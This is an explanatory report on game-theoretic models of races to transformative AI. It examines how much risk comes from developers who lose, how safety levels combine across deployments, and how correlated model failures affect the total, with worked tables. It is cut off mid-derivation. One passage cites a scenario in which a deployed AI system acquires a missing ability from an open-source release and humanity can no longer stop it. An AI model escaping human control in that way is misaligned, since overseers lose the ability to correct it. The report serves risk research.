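# Risk from AI developers who lose the race: later deployments and the spread of capabilities after the first transformative AI

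## What race models assume about the losers

A race to transformative AI is a competition between developers, which may be companies or states, to be the first to build AI that could change the economy or the balance of power as much as the industrial revolution did. The prize for coming first may be profit, security or influence over the others. A developer can finish sooner by taking fewer precautions, but a system built with too few may cause a disaster that harms every developer. Since the early 2010s, researchers have used game theory to work out how much danger such a race creates. In an early model that several later ones build on, only the winner's system can cause the disaster. The other developers add no danger once somebody has won, even though they could keep working on their own systems.

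Precautions slow a developer down because staff and computing power used for safety cannot also go into capability. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that haste also harms safety research, because researchers rely on current AI systems as tools and would have half as long to use each generation if developers advanced twice as fast. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) describes an older example of haste. During the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bomb, the physicist Edward Teller feared that a fusion reaction could ignite the atmosphere, and he privately urged the government to wait for more calculations and tests. The team showed that this was improbable, but Teller and his colleagues kept worrying until after the first test. The government pressed ahead partly because it did not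 know how far Germany had got.

### The model of 2013

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this trade-off as a one-round game with any number n of developers.

1. Chance gives each developer a capability x, which is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and a ceiling µ.
2. Each developer picks a safety level s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety).
3. Each developer's performance is x − s, so a unit of safety costs a unit of performance.
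4. The developer with the highest performance wins, which means that it builds its AI first.
5. The winner deploys its AI: it puts the system to use, inside or outside its own organisation, so that failures can affect the world. With probability s all goes well. With probability 1 − s there is a disaster.

A developer gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival's AI succeeds. Here e stands for enmity, used to mean how much a developer loses when its rival wins safely. It ranges from 0, where the developer does not care who wins, to 1, where a rival's safe victory is as bad as disaster. Emery-Xu and colleagues attribute enmity to existing rivalry and to the harm that losing would do to one's security. They presume that the United States would have run smaller risks with the atomic bomb if its competitor had been Britain.

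Armstrong and colleagues then look for the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no developer could do better by changing only its own. In the simplest case, no developer knows anyone's capabilities, including its own. A developer that lowers its safety level s by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/µ, and winning in a rival's place is worth s × e. But it already had a 1/n chance of winning, and in that case the cut only adds danger, which lowers its expected payoff by ε/n. The gain and loss balance at s = µ/(en). With µ = 1 and e = 0.9, two developers both choose a safety level of about 0.56, which leaves a 44% risk of disaster.

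In the game, disaster can occur only at the fifth step, and the risk depends only on the winner's safety level. A footnote explains that if another team got a disastrous AI first by taking fewer precautions, that team would by definition have won. This argument is sound for everything up to and including the first AI, but it does not cover a second AI that arrives a year later.

Armstrong and colleagues leave out a second AI because they assume the first will be "very powerful and transformative". They point to arguments by the statistician I. J. Good and the philosopher David Chalmers that the first true AIs would probably be extremely powerful. Although they do not use the word "decisive", the first AI is decisive in their game because it either brings disaster on everyone or settles who gets the prize, and the game then ends. They call the model simple and list ways to refine it, such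 as fuzzy information about capabilities or levels of enmity that vary between pairs of teams, but the list does not include later deployments by the losers. In the journal version, *Racing to the precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2016) offer their results as a guide to safer development, provided the results persist in "more realistic models and analysis".

### A worked example

The case that matters most for the losers is when two developers know each other's capabilities. The more capable developer is the leader, the other is the follower, and Δ is the gap between their capabilities. Armstrong and colleagues show that the leader always wins and sets its safety at Δ/e, or at 1 if Δ/e is larger than 1. Emery-Xu and colleagues solve a more general version of the game and also give the follower's safety, which is (1 − e) times the leader's.

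Suppose Δ = 0.3 and e = 0.9, with capabilities of, say, 0.8 and 0.5. If the leader chose a safety level of 0.5, the follower could make up the gap of 0.3 by going just below 0.2. It would then win an AI that works about one time in five, for an expected value of nearly 0.2. Letting the leader win would bring the follower only 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05, so the follower would undercut, and the leader has to lower its safety level. The undercutting stops when the leader reaches 0.3/0.9, or about 0.33. To overtake at that point, the follower would have to drop just below 0.03, which is worth about 0.03 to it, the same as letting the leader win (0.1 × 0.33). The leader has no reason to go lower, because it already wins and a further cut would only make its AI less likely to work.

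| | Leader | Follower |
|---|---|---|
| Capability, x | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| Safety level, s | 0.33 | 0.03 |
| Performance, x − s | 0.47 | 0.47 |
| Chance of disaster if it deploys, 1 − s | 67% | 97% |
| Part of the model's disaster risk? | yes | no |

In the model, the risk of disaster is 67%, which is the risk from the leader's system alone. The follower's system would almost certainly go wrong if deployed, but the result doesn't include that risk. The follower's low safety affects the result only by pressuring the leader to lower its own.

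Greater enmity (e) raises the follower's risk of disaster as much as the leader's, but the model's output includes only the leader's. At e = 0.5 and the same gap, the leader's safety is 0.6 and the follower's is 0.3, which gives the leader's system a 40% chance of disaster and the follower's a 70% chance. At e = 1, the leader's safety falls to 0.3 and the follower takes no precautions, so the risks rise to 70% for the leader's system and 100% for the follower's.

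The number of developers also affects risk indirectly. With µ = 1 and e = 0.9, the formula that Armstrong and colleagues derive for known capabilities gives an average risk of 63% for two developers and 81% for five. The risk rises because the top two developers are likely to be closer together when there are more competitors, and a smaller gap makes the leader less careful. The model still has only one AI system, however many developers compete.

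The loser is the less careful developer except when neither developer knows either one's capability, in which case both choose the same safety level. When each developer knows its own capability but not its rival's, the equilibrium safety level rises in proportion to capability, up to a maximum of 1, so the stronger developer wins and is also the safer of the two.

One feature of the table comes from the rule that the developer with the highest performance always wins. Emery-Xu and colleagues replace this rule with a probability that depends on decisiveness, m, which measures how strongly a small lead in performance raises the chance of winning. A developer with a lead of 0.1 wins about 62% of the time at m = 5 and about 99% of the time at m = 50, and as m grows without limit the game becomes the 2013 game. At moderate m a careless follower sometimes wins, and its safety level matters only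 when it does. The basic version of their game still has one deployment and one source of disaster.

### When it is right to leave the losers out

A race model's total risk is correct without the losers if none of them ever deploys a system capable of causing a disaster. This holds if the losers never build such a system, if they build one but choose not to deploy it, or if the winner stops them.

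The first assumption is hard to reconcile with how technologies usually spread. In *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, Critch and Krueger (2020) propose the "multiplicity thesis", which holds that soon after one powerful AI system exists, its creators will have reasons to duplicate and sell it, and other research groups, having seen what it can do, will have reasons to replicate it. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) also warns that winner-take-all assumptions may fail if several actors arrive within a short time of each other, or if espionage and independent discovery make a monopoly impossible. These arguments are about incentives and don't establish how long the delay would be. They would fail, at least for a time, if one developer made a sudden breakthrough that nobody else could reconstruct.

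A developer that loses the race has one new reason to hold off on deployment, since the prize that led it to cut corners is gone. But it may not face a clear choice. Critch and Krueger count two kinds of event as the deployment of transformative AI: the release of a system that is already transformative, and the moment when a system already in use becomes transformative. A loser whose product is on the market and improving could therefore deploy transformative AI without deciding to. Critch and Krueger also mention deliberate deployment by a military or terrorist group in a desperate attempt to overthrow its competitors by force.

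The third way requires the winner to have a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead large enough to prevail over all rivals. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) identifies as a key issue whether the winner could turn a technological lead into such an advantage. This is the condition the 2013 model comes closest to meeting, because a "very powerful" first AI might give its owner the means to stop everyone else. But the winner would also have to be willing to use those means, and to use them quickly enough, and the game includes no move in which the winner does so.

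### The challenge, and a question of timing

The sharpest objection to the assumption came in a draft of *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Emery, Park and Trager, 2022), which extends the model. Emery, Park and Trager call it "extreme" to treat the winner as the sole source of risk, because the losers' unaligned systems (those pursuing aims their developers did not intend) could also do significant harm. They instead let the loser's safety level count for a share of the total. They add that if progress towards transformative AI is gradual, even the laggards will have fairly high capabilities by the time the race is over.

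The journal version makes the same change to the model but gives a different reason for it. Emery-Xu and colleagues write that real races proceed as a series of steps, and that if each test carries some risk, the choices of both winner and loser matter. Their example is the American satellite test that failed in December 1957. The United States had already lost that race, because the Soviet Union had put Sputnik into orbit in October.

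The two reasons point to dangers at different times. During the race, developers test and use systems less capable than the one they are racing to build, and any of these might do harm. After the race, a developer who lost may deploy a system as capable as the winner's. A policy that addresses one danger may not address the other. For example, an agreement on safe testing that lapses when somebody wins does not reduce the second danger. The 2013 footnote excludes the first danger by defining the race as over when the first AI appears, and the assumption that the first AI is very powerful excludes the second.

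Critch and Krueger describe a danger that two groups create together. One group runs a powerful AI system that lacks some key ability. Another group releases an open-source algorithm, and the first group's system learns of it and acquires the missing ability. Humanity can then no longer stop the system. The second group caused the disaster as much as the first did, even though it never had the leading system.

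*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) combines a strictly winner-takes-all prize with a catastrophe that harms winner and loser alike. The losers therefore have a stake in the winner's safety, but sharing the harm does not by itself make them a source of danger.

Models from 2026 differ in what they assume about the losers. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models a race with no finish line. Two firms keep advancing while a safety threshold rises at a fixed rate, and the chance of disaster at any moment depends on how far the more capable firm is above that threshold. In one equilibrium, the leader pauses while the follower races at full speed to catch up. The follower's racing is harmless in the model because a system behind the frontier adds no risk. Both firms also face the same threshold, so the model cannot represent a follower that is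 worse at safety than the leader.

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, counts the risk from every developer, but only while the race lasts. A catastrophe that starts at any of three companies destroys the stakes of all three. In the baseline, they take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, with a 75% chance of catastrophe on the way. Gan takes these figures from a scenario by the AI Futures Project and presents them as an illustration rather than an estimate. Gan then assumes that the danger ends when AI reaches the last level, for example because such an AI, still under control, can help to align its successors. That may be a reasonable hope for a company that has one under control, but it leaves out the risk from a newcomer that begins the same dangerous development after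 the three have finished.

Risk remains after the race only if the world survives the winner's deployment, which it does one time in three in the worked example. The follower then still has a system at safety level 0.03, which it prepared while competing for a prize the winner now holds. It might deploy the system as it is or spend another year on precautions, but a single-round game does not model that choice.

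## Counting the loser's safety as a share of the whole

A simple way to bring the follower's low safety level into the total is to give it a weight. Emery-Xu and colleagues do this in an extension of their two-player game, published in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution*. They write γ (gamma) for the winner's weight, which can be anything from 0.5 to 1, and give the rest of the weight to the loser:

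overall safety = γ × winner's s + (1 − γ) × loser's s

Overall safety is the probability that no disaster happens. As before, the winner's payoff is 1 and the loser's is 1 − e, but both get 0 if there is a disaster. The loser's precautions have no effect on the risk at γ = 1, as in the 2013 model, and matter as much as the winner's at γ = 0.5.

In the earlier worked example, the leader had a safety level of 0.33, the follower had 0.03, and the risk of disaster was 67%. If both kept those levels, the risk would be 74% at γ = 0.75 and 82% at γ = 0.5. But the developers would choose different levels, because counting a developer's precautions even when it loses changes its incentives. Most of the extension is about which levels they would choose.

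### A race that luck can decide

Emery-Xu and colleagues use a logistic contest function to turn a lead in performance into a probability of winning:

chance of winning = 1 / (1 + exp(−m × lead))

The lead is the developer's performance minus its rival's, exp is the exponential function, and m is decisiveness. Two developers with equal performance each win half the time. The same is true at any lead when m = 0.

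The function suits research because it allows for luck, which sometimes lets a weaker team finish first. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect m to be low when researchers must search through many ideas for one that works, and high when the new technology is an iteration of an existing one. m can also change during a race. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium-235 a bomb would need ranged from one pound to 44 tons, so nobody could say how much closer a given investment would bring a country to a bomb. By 1942 the United States could accurately forecast how long the remaining work would take. Emery-Xu and colleagues treat this as a rise in decisiveness and connect it with the American decision to go ahead with the first test despite Teller's fears.

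Other race models use the same function. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) applies it to two countries, with a measure of technological uncertainty in place of 1/m. Its countries can choose only between a moratorium and racing at a fixed safety level of 0.85, whereas the developers here can pick any level between 0 and 1.

With γ = 1 and unlimited m, the game gives the same safety levels that Armstrong and colleagues found for two developers. These levels, each capped at 1, are µ/(2e) when nobody knows any capability, x/(1 + e) for a developer that knows only its own capability x, and Δ/e for the leader when both capabilities are known.

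Greater decisiveness (m) usually makes the race more dangerous, because cutting corners then does more to raise a developer's chance of winning. Emery-Xu and colleagues prove this for the cases in which developers do not know each other's capabilities. When capabilities are public, they prove only that the risk is higher when m is unlimited than when it is close to 0. In their simulations of that case, the risk rises sharply with m and then falls slightly once m exceeds 20.

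### When nobody knows any capability

If no developer knows even its own capability, both face the same decision and choose the same safety level:

s = µ × [γ + (1 − γ)(1 − e)] / (2eK)

K is a number between 0 and 1 that depends on decisiveness and approaches 1 as m grows. If the formula gives more than 1, both developers choose 1.

Counting the loser's safety affects only the part in square brackets. A developer that adds a little safety expects to win half the time. When it wins, its added safety has a weight of γ and protects a prize worth 1. When it loses, its added safety has a weight of 1 − γ and protects an outcome worth only 1 − e to it. At γ = 1, the bracketed part equals 1. At any lower γ, some of the benefit of its added safety moves from the case where it wins to the case where its rival wins.

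The brackets simplify to 1 − e(1 − γ), so counting the loser cuts safety by the fraction e(1 − γ), as long as safety was already below its ceiling. With γ = 0.5, the cut is 45% at e = 0.9 and 25% at e = 0.5. At e = 0 there is no cut, because a developer that doesn't mind who wins values its own care equally in both cases.

Emery-Xu and colleagues call this a public-good effect and compare it to air pollution. A public good benefits people who did not contribute to it, so those who could supply it tend to supply too little. Since 1985, states have cut their sulphur emissions far more than their nitrogen oxide emissions. Emery-Xu and colleagues attribute the difference to γ being far higher for sulphur, which means a state keeps more of the benefit of its own cuts.

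The formula gives the following risks of disaster for µ = 1.44 and e = 0.9, the values that Emery-Xu and colleagues use in their main simulations.

| Winner's weight, γ | m = 5 | m = 10 | Unlimited m |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 11% | 20% |
| 0.75 | 23% | 31% | 38% |
| 0.5 | 46% | 51% | 56% |

At m = 5, the race carries almost no risk of disaster when only the winner's safety counts, but nearly an even chance of disaster when both developers' safety counts equally. Both developers choose the same level of safety, so the increase comes entirely from their weaker incentive to be careful.

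### When each developer knows only its own capability

A developer that knows its own capability also knows roughly how likely it is to win. Write F for that probability. One more unit of safety is then worth

V = γF + (1 − γ)(1 − e)(1 − F)

to the developer. The first term is for the case in which it wins and the second for the case in which it loses. The equilibrium safety level is a ratio built from V, and Emery-Xu and colleagues find the general expression too complicated to interpret directly, so they look at extreme levels of enmity. As e approaches 0, everybody takes full precautions.

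The results are easier to follow at e = 1, especially with unlimited decisiveness and µ = 1. A developer with capability x then has safety xγ/(1 + γ), which is half its capability at γ = 1 and a third at γ = 0.5. The winner's capability averages 2/3 and the loser's averages 1/3.

- If only the winner counts, average safety is half of 2/3, so the risk is 67%.
- If the loser counts equally but nobody changes their behaviour, average safety is half of 1/2, and the risk is 75%.
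- Once both developers respond by cutting their safety from a half to a third of their capability, average safety is a third of 1/2, and the risk is 83%.

The share rises from 67% to 75% because the loser is the less careful of the two, and from 75% to 83% because of the public-good effect.

Emery-Xu and colleagues call the other cause of higher risk a selection effect, but use the term for two different things. When capabilities are public, they mean that the loser, who is usually the weaker developer and has usually taken fewer precautions, now contributes to the total. When capabilities are private, they mean a change in which developers take the most risk. If enmity is below 1, a weak developer gains little from skipping precautions, because it will probably lose anyway. Its precautions also make its rival's success safer, and it has a small stake in that success. The weakest developers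 therefore become more careful, and at low enough e and γ they take every precaution. The riskiest developers are now those of moderately high capability, who win more often than the weakest do.

So even in this model, the loser is not always the careless one. A developer has a strong reason to cut corners on safety if it has a real chance of catching up, but may have none if it has no chance. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) offers some experimental support for the claim about developers who could catch up. Participants who were behind were more likely to choose the unsafe option, though they were playing a simplified game rather than developing AI.

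### When both capabilities are known

When capabilities are public and decisiveness is limited, no formula gives the equilibrium, so Emery-Xu and colleagues compute it numerically. They use e = 0.9 and µ = 1.44, with m = 5 and m = 10, and vary γ from 0.5 to 1. As γ rises, the loser's safety counts for less and the risk of disaster falls steadily, as it does in the other two information cases.

The two developers from the earlier example have capabilities of 0.8 and 0.5 and an enmity of 0.9. Solving the game for m = 5 gives these results.

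| | γ = 1 | γ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Leader's safety level | 0.57 | 0.39 |
| Follower's safety level | 0.38 | 0.09 |
| Leader's chance of winning | 63% | 50% |
| Risk of disaster | 50% | 76% |

At γ = 0.5, overall safety is the same whoever wins, so both developers gain equally from winning. They end up with equal performance, and the leader uses its whole advantage in capability to be safer than its rival. Both are still much less careful than at γ = 1.

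Almost all of the extra risk comes from this change in behaviour. If both developers had kept their safety levels from the γ = 1 column, weighting those levels equally would have raised the risk only from 50% to about 53%. The follower already wins 37% of the time at m = 5, so the γ = 1 figure includes much of the danger from its carelessness. In a more decisive race, where the follower rarely wins, giving weight to its safety level raises the risk by more.

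Public information can make a race safer, because developers compete less when they learn that they are far apart, or more dangerous, because they cut corners when they learn that they are close. At γ = 1, with e = 0.9 and µ = 1.44, the race is safer with public than with private capabilities when m is below 6, and more dangerous above that. The race in which nobody knows anything is never more dangerous than the one with private capabilities.

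Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the two effects with Cold War races. The public launch of Sputnik led President Eisenhower to give priority to an American satellite project he had been content to leave behind schedule. In the missile race, Soviet capabilities were secret and the US Air Force believed it was far behind, so the United States built quickly. By 1961 it had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. These cases fit the model's account of who hurries, but they are mostly evidence about speed and numbers of weapons. They provide little evidence about how many precautions each side gave up, and they cannot show how much of the total danger came from the losing side.

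### How enmity adds to the effect

Emery-Xu and colleagues also vary enmity under public information, with µ = 0.72, comparing γ = 1 with γ = 0.55 and m = 5 with m = 8. Risk rises with enmity in every combination, but it rises earliest and fastest when the loser's weight and decisiveness are both high. In that case, risk can come close to its maximum while enmity is still low.

The formula for the case without information partly explains this. With µ = 1.44 and unlimited decisiveness, both developers take full precautions until enmity passes 0.72 if only the winner's safety counts, or 0.53 if the loser's counts equally. Enmity makes a developer care less about a safe outcome in which it has lost, and a lower γ means more of its own precautions go towards that outcome.

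So far, both developers have considered a disaster equally bad. When Emery-Xu and colleagues let these views differ, a developer that fears disaster takes fewer precautions if its rival is reckless than if its rival is cautious. They are thinking of democracies and autocracies, and they assume that democracies consider a disaster worse.

### What the average assumes

An average lets one developer's care make up for another's carelessness. Suppose γ = 0.5 and one developer takes full precautions while the other takes none. Overall safety is 0.5, the same as if both had chosen 0.5. But if the careless developer's system could cause a disaster by itself, it would certainly do so, and the other developer's precautions would not help. Weighted sums suit pollution because the harm depends on the total amount in the air, so a tonne that one country removes can offset a tonne that another emits.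 A safe AI system does not offset an unsafe one unless it can defend against it.

The formula is exactly right if there is a single dangerous event, such as one critical test, and γ is the probability that the winner's system is the one involved. The chance of avoiding disaster is then γ times the winner's safety plus (1 − γ) times the loser's. But in this case the loser takes over part of the winner's danger without adding a second danger. If two developers each have a safety level of 0.56, the risk of disaster is 44% whether γ is 1 or 0.5. If both developers deploy and either deployment can end in disaster, the formula understates the risk for any given pair of safety levels.

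Averaging also affects developers' incentives. Emery-Xu and colleagues write that when others invest less in safety, the expected return on a developer's own safety falls. In an average, a unit of care adds the same amount to overall safety however careless the rival is, so the return can fall only because a rival that cuts corners is more likely to win. *Racing to Ruin* (2026), which models firms that decide how far to advance a dangerous technology, describes a more direct way for the return to fall, which a weighted average cannot produce. Firms that already face a severe background risk have little future left to protect, so they lose little by adding to that risk.

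Emery-Xu and colleagues assume the value of γ and do not estimate it for AI or for any historical race. They also keep it the same however far the loser is behind the winner. *Racing to Ruin* suggests a possible extension in which risk depends on every firm's technology, and the second firm matters almost as much as the leader when it is near the frontier. In terms of γ, this would mean a value near 0.5 in a close race and near 1 when the follower is far behind. The tables above would then overstate the danger from distant followers, and the figures for γ = 0.5 would apply mainly to close ones.

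The lower limit of 0.5 rules out a loser whose choices matter more than the winner's. That may be reasonable for one follower with a weaker system. But the extension has only two players, so it can't represent a case where ten followers each have a small weight but together outweigh the winner.

### Tests before the win and deployments after it

Emery-Xu and colleagues justify the loser's share by pointing to the risky tests that both developers run during the race. The model fits this fairly well, because both are still competing when they run the tests and so are giving up safety for performance, and the loser's tests can do harm even though it never finishes first. They conclude that overall safety falls as the eventual loser is "allowed to conduct more powerful tests", which suggests that γ partly stands for how capable the loser's systems are during the race. But the game has only one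 choice of safety and one outcome, while a series of tests gives several chances for a disaster and lets developers learn from a failed test before the next one.

The game fits deployment after the win less well. A follower that keeps working may reach the winner's level of capability a year or two later, so its share of the danger could grow over time, whereas γ is fixed. The winner might also use that time to stop the follower or help make its system safer, but the game includes neither option. The payoffs also assume that a disaster takes away the winner's entire prize, but if the follower causes one three years after the race, the winner has already had three years of benefits.

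The larger problem is that the follower's reason for being careless disappears once it has lost. In the table for γ = 0.5, it chooses a safety level of 0.09 because precautions would reduce its performance while it can still win. After it loses, its payoff is (1 − e) times overall safety, which rises with its own safety level, so at any enmity below 1 it would choose full precautions if it could choose again at no cost. The model's figures therefore apply to a deployment after the win only if the follower cannot afford to make its system safer, or if it still has something to gain by deploying quickly. The game has no prize for coming second, so it gives no estimate of how strong the motive to deploy quickly would be.

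## When each deployment can cause a disaster by itself

If any deployed system can cause a disaster by itself, the world is safe only if every deployment goes well. One developer's care can't make up for another's carelessness, as it could in the weighted average. Suppose n developers each deploy a system with a probability p of causing a disaster. Suppose also that the failures are independent, so that one system's failure makes another's neither more nor less likely. The chance that all n deployments go well is (1 − p)ⁿ, which gives

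total risk = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

At p = 5%, the total risk is 5% with one deployer, 23% with five and 40% with ten. It rises more slowly than the number of deployers because one more system changes the outcome only if none of the others causes a disaster. The tenth deployer adds about 3 percentage points. To bring the total for ten deployers down to 5%, each would have to cut its risk to about 0.5%.

If developers differ in how careful they are, (1 − p)ⁿ becomes the product of their safety levels. If two developers with safety levels of 0.56, as in the simplest case of the 2013 model, both deployed and either system could cause the disaster, the total risk would be 69%, compared with 44% using their average safety level.

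### Failures with a shared cause

Systems from different developers may fail for the same reason, for example because they rely on the same safety technique or were trained on similar data. If each system's own risk stays the same, a shared cause lowers the total risk, because some of the failures coincide. If ten systems each have a 5% risk of failure that comes entirely from one shared flaw, either all ten fail or none does, and the total risk is also only 5%.

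The table also gives a case between the two extremes, in which a flaw common to all the systems has a 2.5% chance of causing a disaster and separate causes raise each system's total risk to 5%.

| Deployers | Independent failures | Half of the risk shared | All of the risk shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| 5 | 23% | 14% | 5% |
| 10 | 40% | 25% | 5% |

With half of the risk shared, ten deployers are about as dangerous as five or six independent ones.

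These figures hold each system's risk at 5%, but sharing can change that risk too. If all developers adopt a technique that is safer than anything they would have built alone, each system's risk falls and the total falls further. If they all copy a flawed technique because the leader used it, each system's risk rises, and the total may rise too. The formula also counts only whether a disaster happens, not how severe it is. If disasters vary in severity, ten simultaneous failures could do far more harm than one, and would leave no working system to help with the recovery.

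Researchers can't estimate the overlap from past AI catastrophes, but they have measured it for ordinary mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 language models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with a third of the time if they had chosen randomly among the three wrong answers. In a second set of 349 models, the rate was 42%, compared with 13% for random choices. Models from the same company or with the same architecture made more similar mistakes, but so did more accurate models, even when they had neither in common. One pair, from Google and the company Writer, gave the same answer to over 99% of the questions that both got wrong, and Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated link between them. If this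 pattern extends to dangerous failures, a follower that has nearly caught up will share more of the leader's faults than a distant one.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports a similar result for forecasting. On 568 questions about future events, the errors of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had correlations of 0.74 to 0.82, where 1 would be a perfect match. It suggests overlapping training data and similar fine-tuning and architecture as explanations. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) warns that the number of providers may therefore overstate how diverse a group of models is.

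*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) objects that any such measurement depends on a baseline. Two models that succeed on easy questions and fail on hard ones will agree more often than they would by chance, even if neither has influenced the other. This matters for deciding whether developers have become too alike, but less for total risk, because a safety problem that is hard for everybody is a shared cause of failure. A bigger limitation is that exam questions don't measure how often two companies would suffer a theft or an operator's mistake at the same time. Those failures depend on each company's staff and security, so they are probably closer to independent.

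### Repeated use

The same formula applies to one system that its developer uses repeatedly, with n as the number of uses. A system with a 5% risk per year has a 40% risk over ten years. Ten systems, each with a 1% risk per year, have a combined risk of 63% over ten years if all failures are independent.

Laboratories that study dangerous viruses are a real example. *Modeling the effects of routine screening for accidental lab-acquired infections* describes the risk of a pandemic as probably low for one facility in one year, but much higher over many facilities and years. In 2017, 14 laboratories were working on bird flu viruses modified to spread through the air between mammals. *Gain-of-Function Research*, an ethical analysis, cites an estimate by Lipsitch and Inglesby that such work has a 0.01% to 0.1% chance of starting a pandemic per laboratory per year. At those rates, 14 laboratories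 would have a 1.4% to 13% chance of starting one within ten years. But the virologist Ron Fouchier, using the same data and allowing for the special precautions in his own work, estimated one pandemic every 33 billion years. The disagreement over p changes the total far more than any plausible change in the number of laboratories.

Uncertainty about p also works like a shared cause. Suppose a type of AI system is equally likely to be perfectly safe or to have a 10% risk. Each system then has an expected risk of 5%, but the total for ten deployers is 33%, not the 40% that independent 5% risks would give, because in half of the cases none of the systems is dangerous. The expected risk also falls over time, because a system that has run safely for several years is more likely to be one of the safe ones. If the yearly risk starts at 5% and halves every year, the total stays below 10% however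 long the system runs. This wouldn't hold if the developer kept making the system more capable, since its past record may not apply to its new abilities.

### Other ways of combining safety

Safety from a global disaster is a public good, and economists have studied how individual contributions to a public good combine. Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding* takes three standard rules from Jack Hirshleifer's 1983 work and illustrates them with a city's defences. Under the total effort rule, the strength of a single wall depends on the combined work of all its builders. Under the weakest link rule, it depends on the wall's lowest part, because attackers can climb over there. Under the best shot rule, there are several walls and only the highest matters.

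The weighted average is a form of total effort. The product isn't one of the three rules, but like the weakest link, it makes one developer's care worth more when the others are careful too. *Weak Links, Good Shots* (2007) calls rules with this property "weaker-link" if they are less extreme than Hirshleifer's weakest link. The table applies each rule to two developers with safety levels of 0.8 and 0.5.

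| Rule | Overall safety | Risk of disaster | A hazard that fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average, equal weights | mean of the levels | 35% | one critical test that either developer may be the one to run |
| Product | levels multiplied together | 60% | escapes of viruses from separate laboratories |
| Weakest link | lowest level | 50% | a physical danger with the same unknown threshold for everybody |
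| Best shot | highest level | 20% | an attack that one good defence can stop |

The weakest link gives a lower risk than the product because it assumes that the systems' failures fully share a cause. The more careful system then fails only if the less careful one does too, so it adds no risk.

The fear that an atomic bomb might ignite the atmosphere is an example of the weakest link. American and German bombs would have been subject to the same physics, so if one had gone off without igniting the air, a second of the same size would have added no risk of this kind. Polborn (2025), in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, recounts that Arthur Compton, one of the leaders of the Manhattan Project, was prepared to stop if the chance of ignition was above about three in a million. Polborn considers such precision a fantasy, since the real uncertainty was whether the physicists had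 the right model. In an early hydrogen bomb test, the yield was two and a half times what the designers had calculated, because they had wrongly treated one isotope in the fuel as inert.

AI probably combines several of these hazards. If all developers control their systems with the same method, and it stops working above some level of capability, the weakest link is a good approximation. The product is a better fit for thefts, operator errors and separate flaws in training. AI Safety Fundamentals, an educational programme, describes two routes to a permanent loss of human control. In one, a single organisation deploys a highly capable system with harmful goals, which fits the product or the weakest link. In the other, many businesses deploy somewhat capable systems with harmful goals. No single deployment is enough to cause the loss of control, and the harm depends on the total, as it does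 with pollution.

These rules also affect how much people contribute. Under total effort, Varian finds that the person with the most to gain relative to cost does all the work and the others do none. Under the weakest link, nobody gains by doing more than the least willing contributor, so everybody matches that level. In *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989) tested such predictions with volunteers and found the least free riding under the weakest link and the most under the best shot.

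A race makes the weakest-link case much less favourable, because a careful developer also gives up some of its chance of winning. In Polborn's model, every developer ends up with a system and chooses how tightly to restrict it. Looser restrictions make a system more competitive, but any system that passes an unknown threshold, which is the same for all developers, causes a catastrophe. A developer that is more careful than its most reckless rival becomes less competitive without making anybody safer, so it loosens its restrictions until the two match. In equilibrium, all developers therefore choose the same level of restrictions, and the developer that most wants to win determines how safe that level can be. Having no restrictions is always an equilibrium.

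Polborn also finds that two rivals can be more dangerous than many. His numerical example assumes that the benefit of winning is a tenth as large as the harm from a catastrophe, and that small differences in strength strongly affect who wins. The risk of catastrophe in the safest equilibrium is then 42% with two developers and 21% with ten. With more developers, a slightly stronger system improves each one's chance of winning by less, so each has less reason to loosen restrictions.

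This result depends on two assumptions. Polborn proves it only when the gain from winning is no larger than the loss from a catastrophe, both measured relative to losing safely, which means enmity e is at most 0.5. At e = 0.9, his formula gives the greatest danger with four developers. He also assumes that a developer that matches the others adds no separate danger, which would be false if each system could fail for separate reasons.

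### What two equal developers would choose

The average and the product also lead developers to choose different safety levels. A small version of the game that Emery-Xu and colleagues use allows a comparison. Their paper covers the winner-only rule and the average, and this report adds the solution for the product. In the small version, two developers have the same capability and know it. The payoffs are again 1 for winning, 1 − e for losing safely and 0 for a disaster. Each developer picks a safety level s before anyone knows who will win. Under the product, the loser also deploys, at the level it picked.

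In equilibrium, a developer has no reason to add or remove a little safety, so what it would lose by adding a little more must equal what it would gain.

When two developers are equal, each wins half the time and the logistic contest function has a slope of m/4. A developer's chance of winning therefore falls at a rate of m/4 per unit of added safety. Winning instead of losing is worth e if there is no disaster, so the lower chance of winning reduces the developer's expected payoff at a rate of (m/4) × e × overall safety. Overall safety is s under the winner-only and average rules, and s × s under the product rule.

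**Benefit.** This depends on the rule.

- If only the winner counts, extra safety helps only when the developer wins, which happens half the time. The benefit is 1/2.
- Under the average, extra safety counts with weight γ when the developer wins and with weight 1 − γ when it loses. The benefit is [γ + (1 − γ)(1 − e)]/2.
- Under the product, extra safety raises the chance of a safe outcome whoever wins, but only if the rival's system does not cause a disaster. A safe outcome is worth 1 or 1 − e with equal probability, so the benefit is s × (2 − e)/2.

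Setting cost equal to benefit gives these safety levels, each capped at 1:

- winner only: s = 2/(em)
- average: s = 2[γ + (1 − γ)(1 − e)]/(em)
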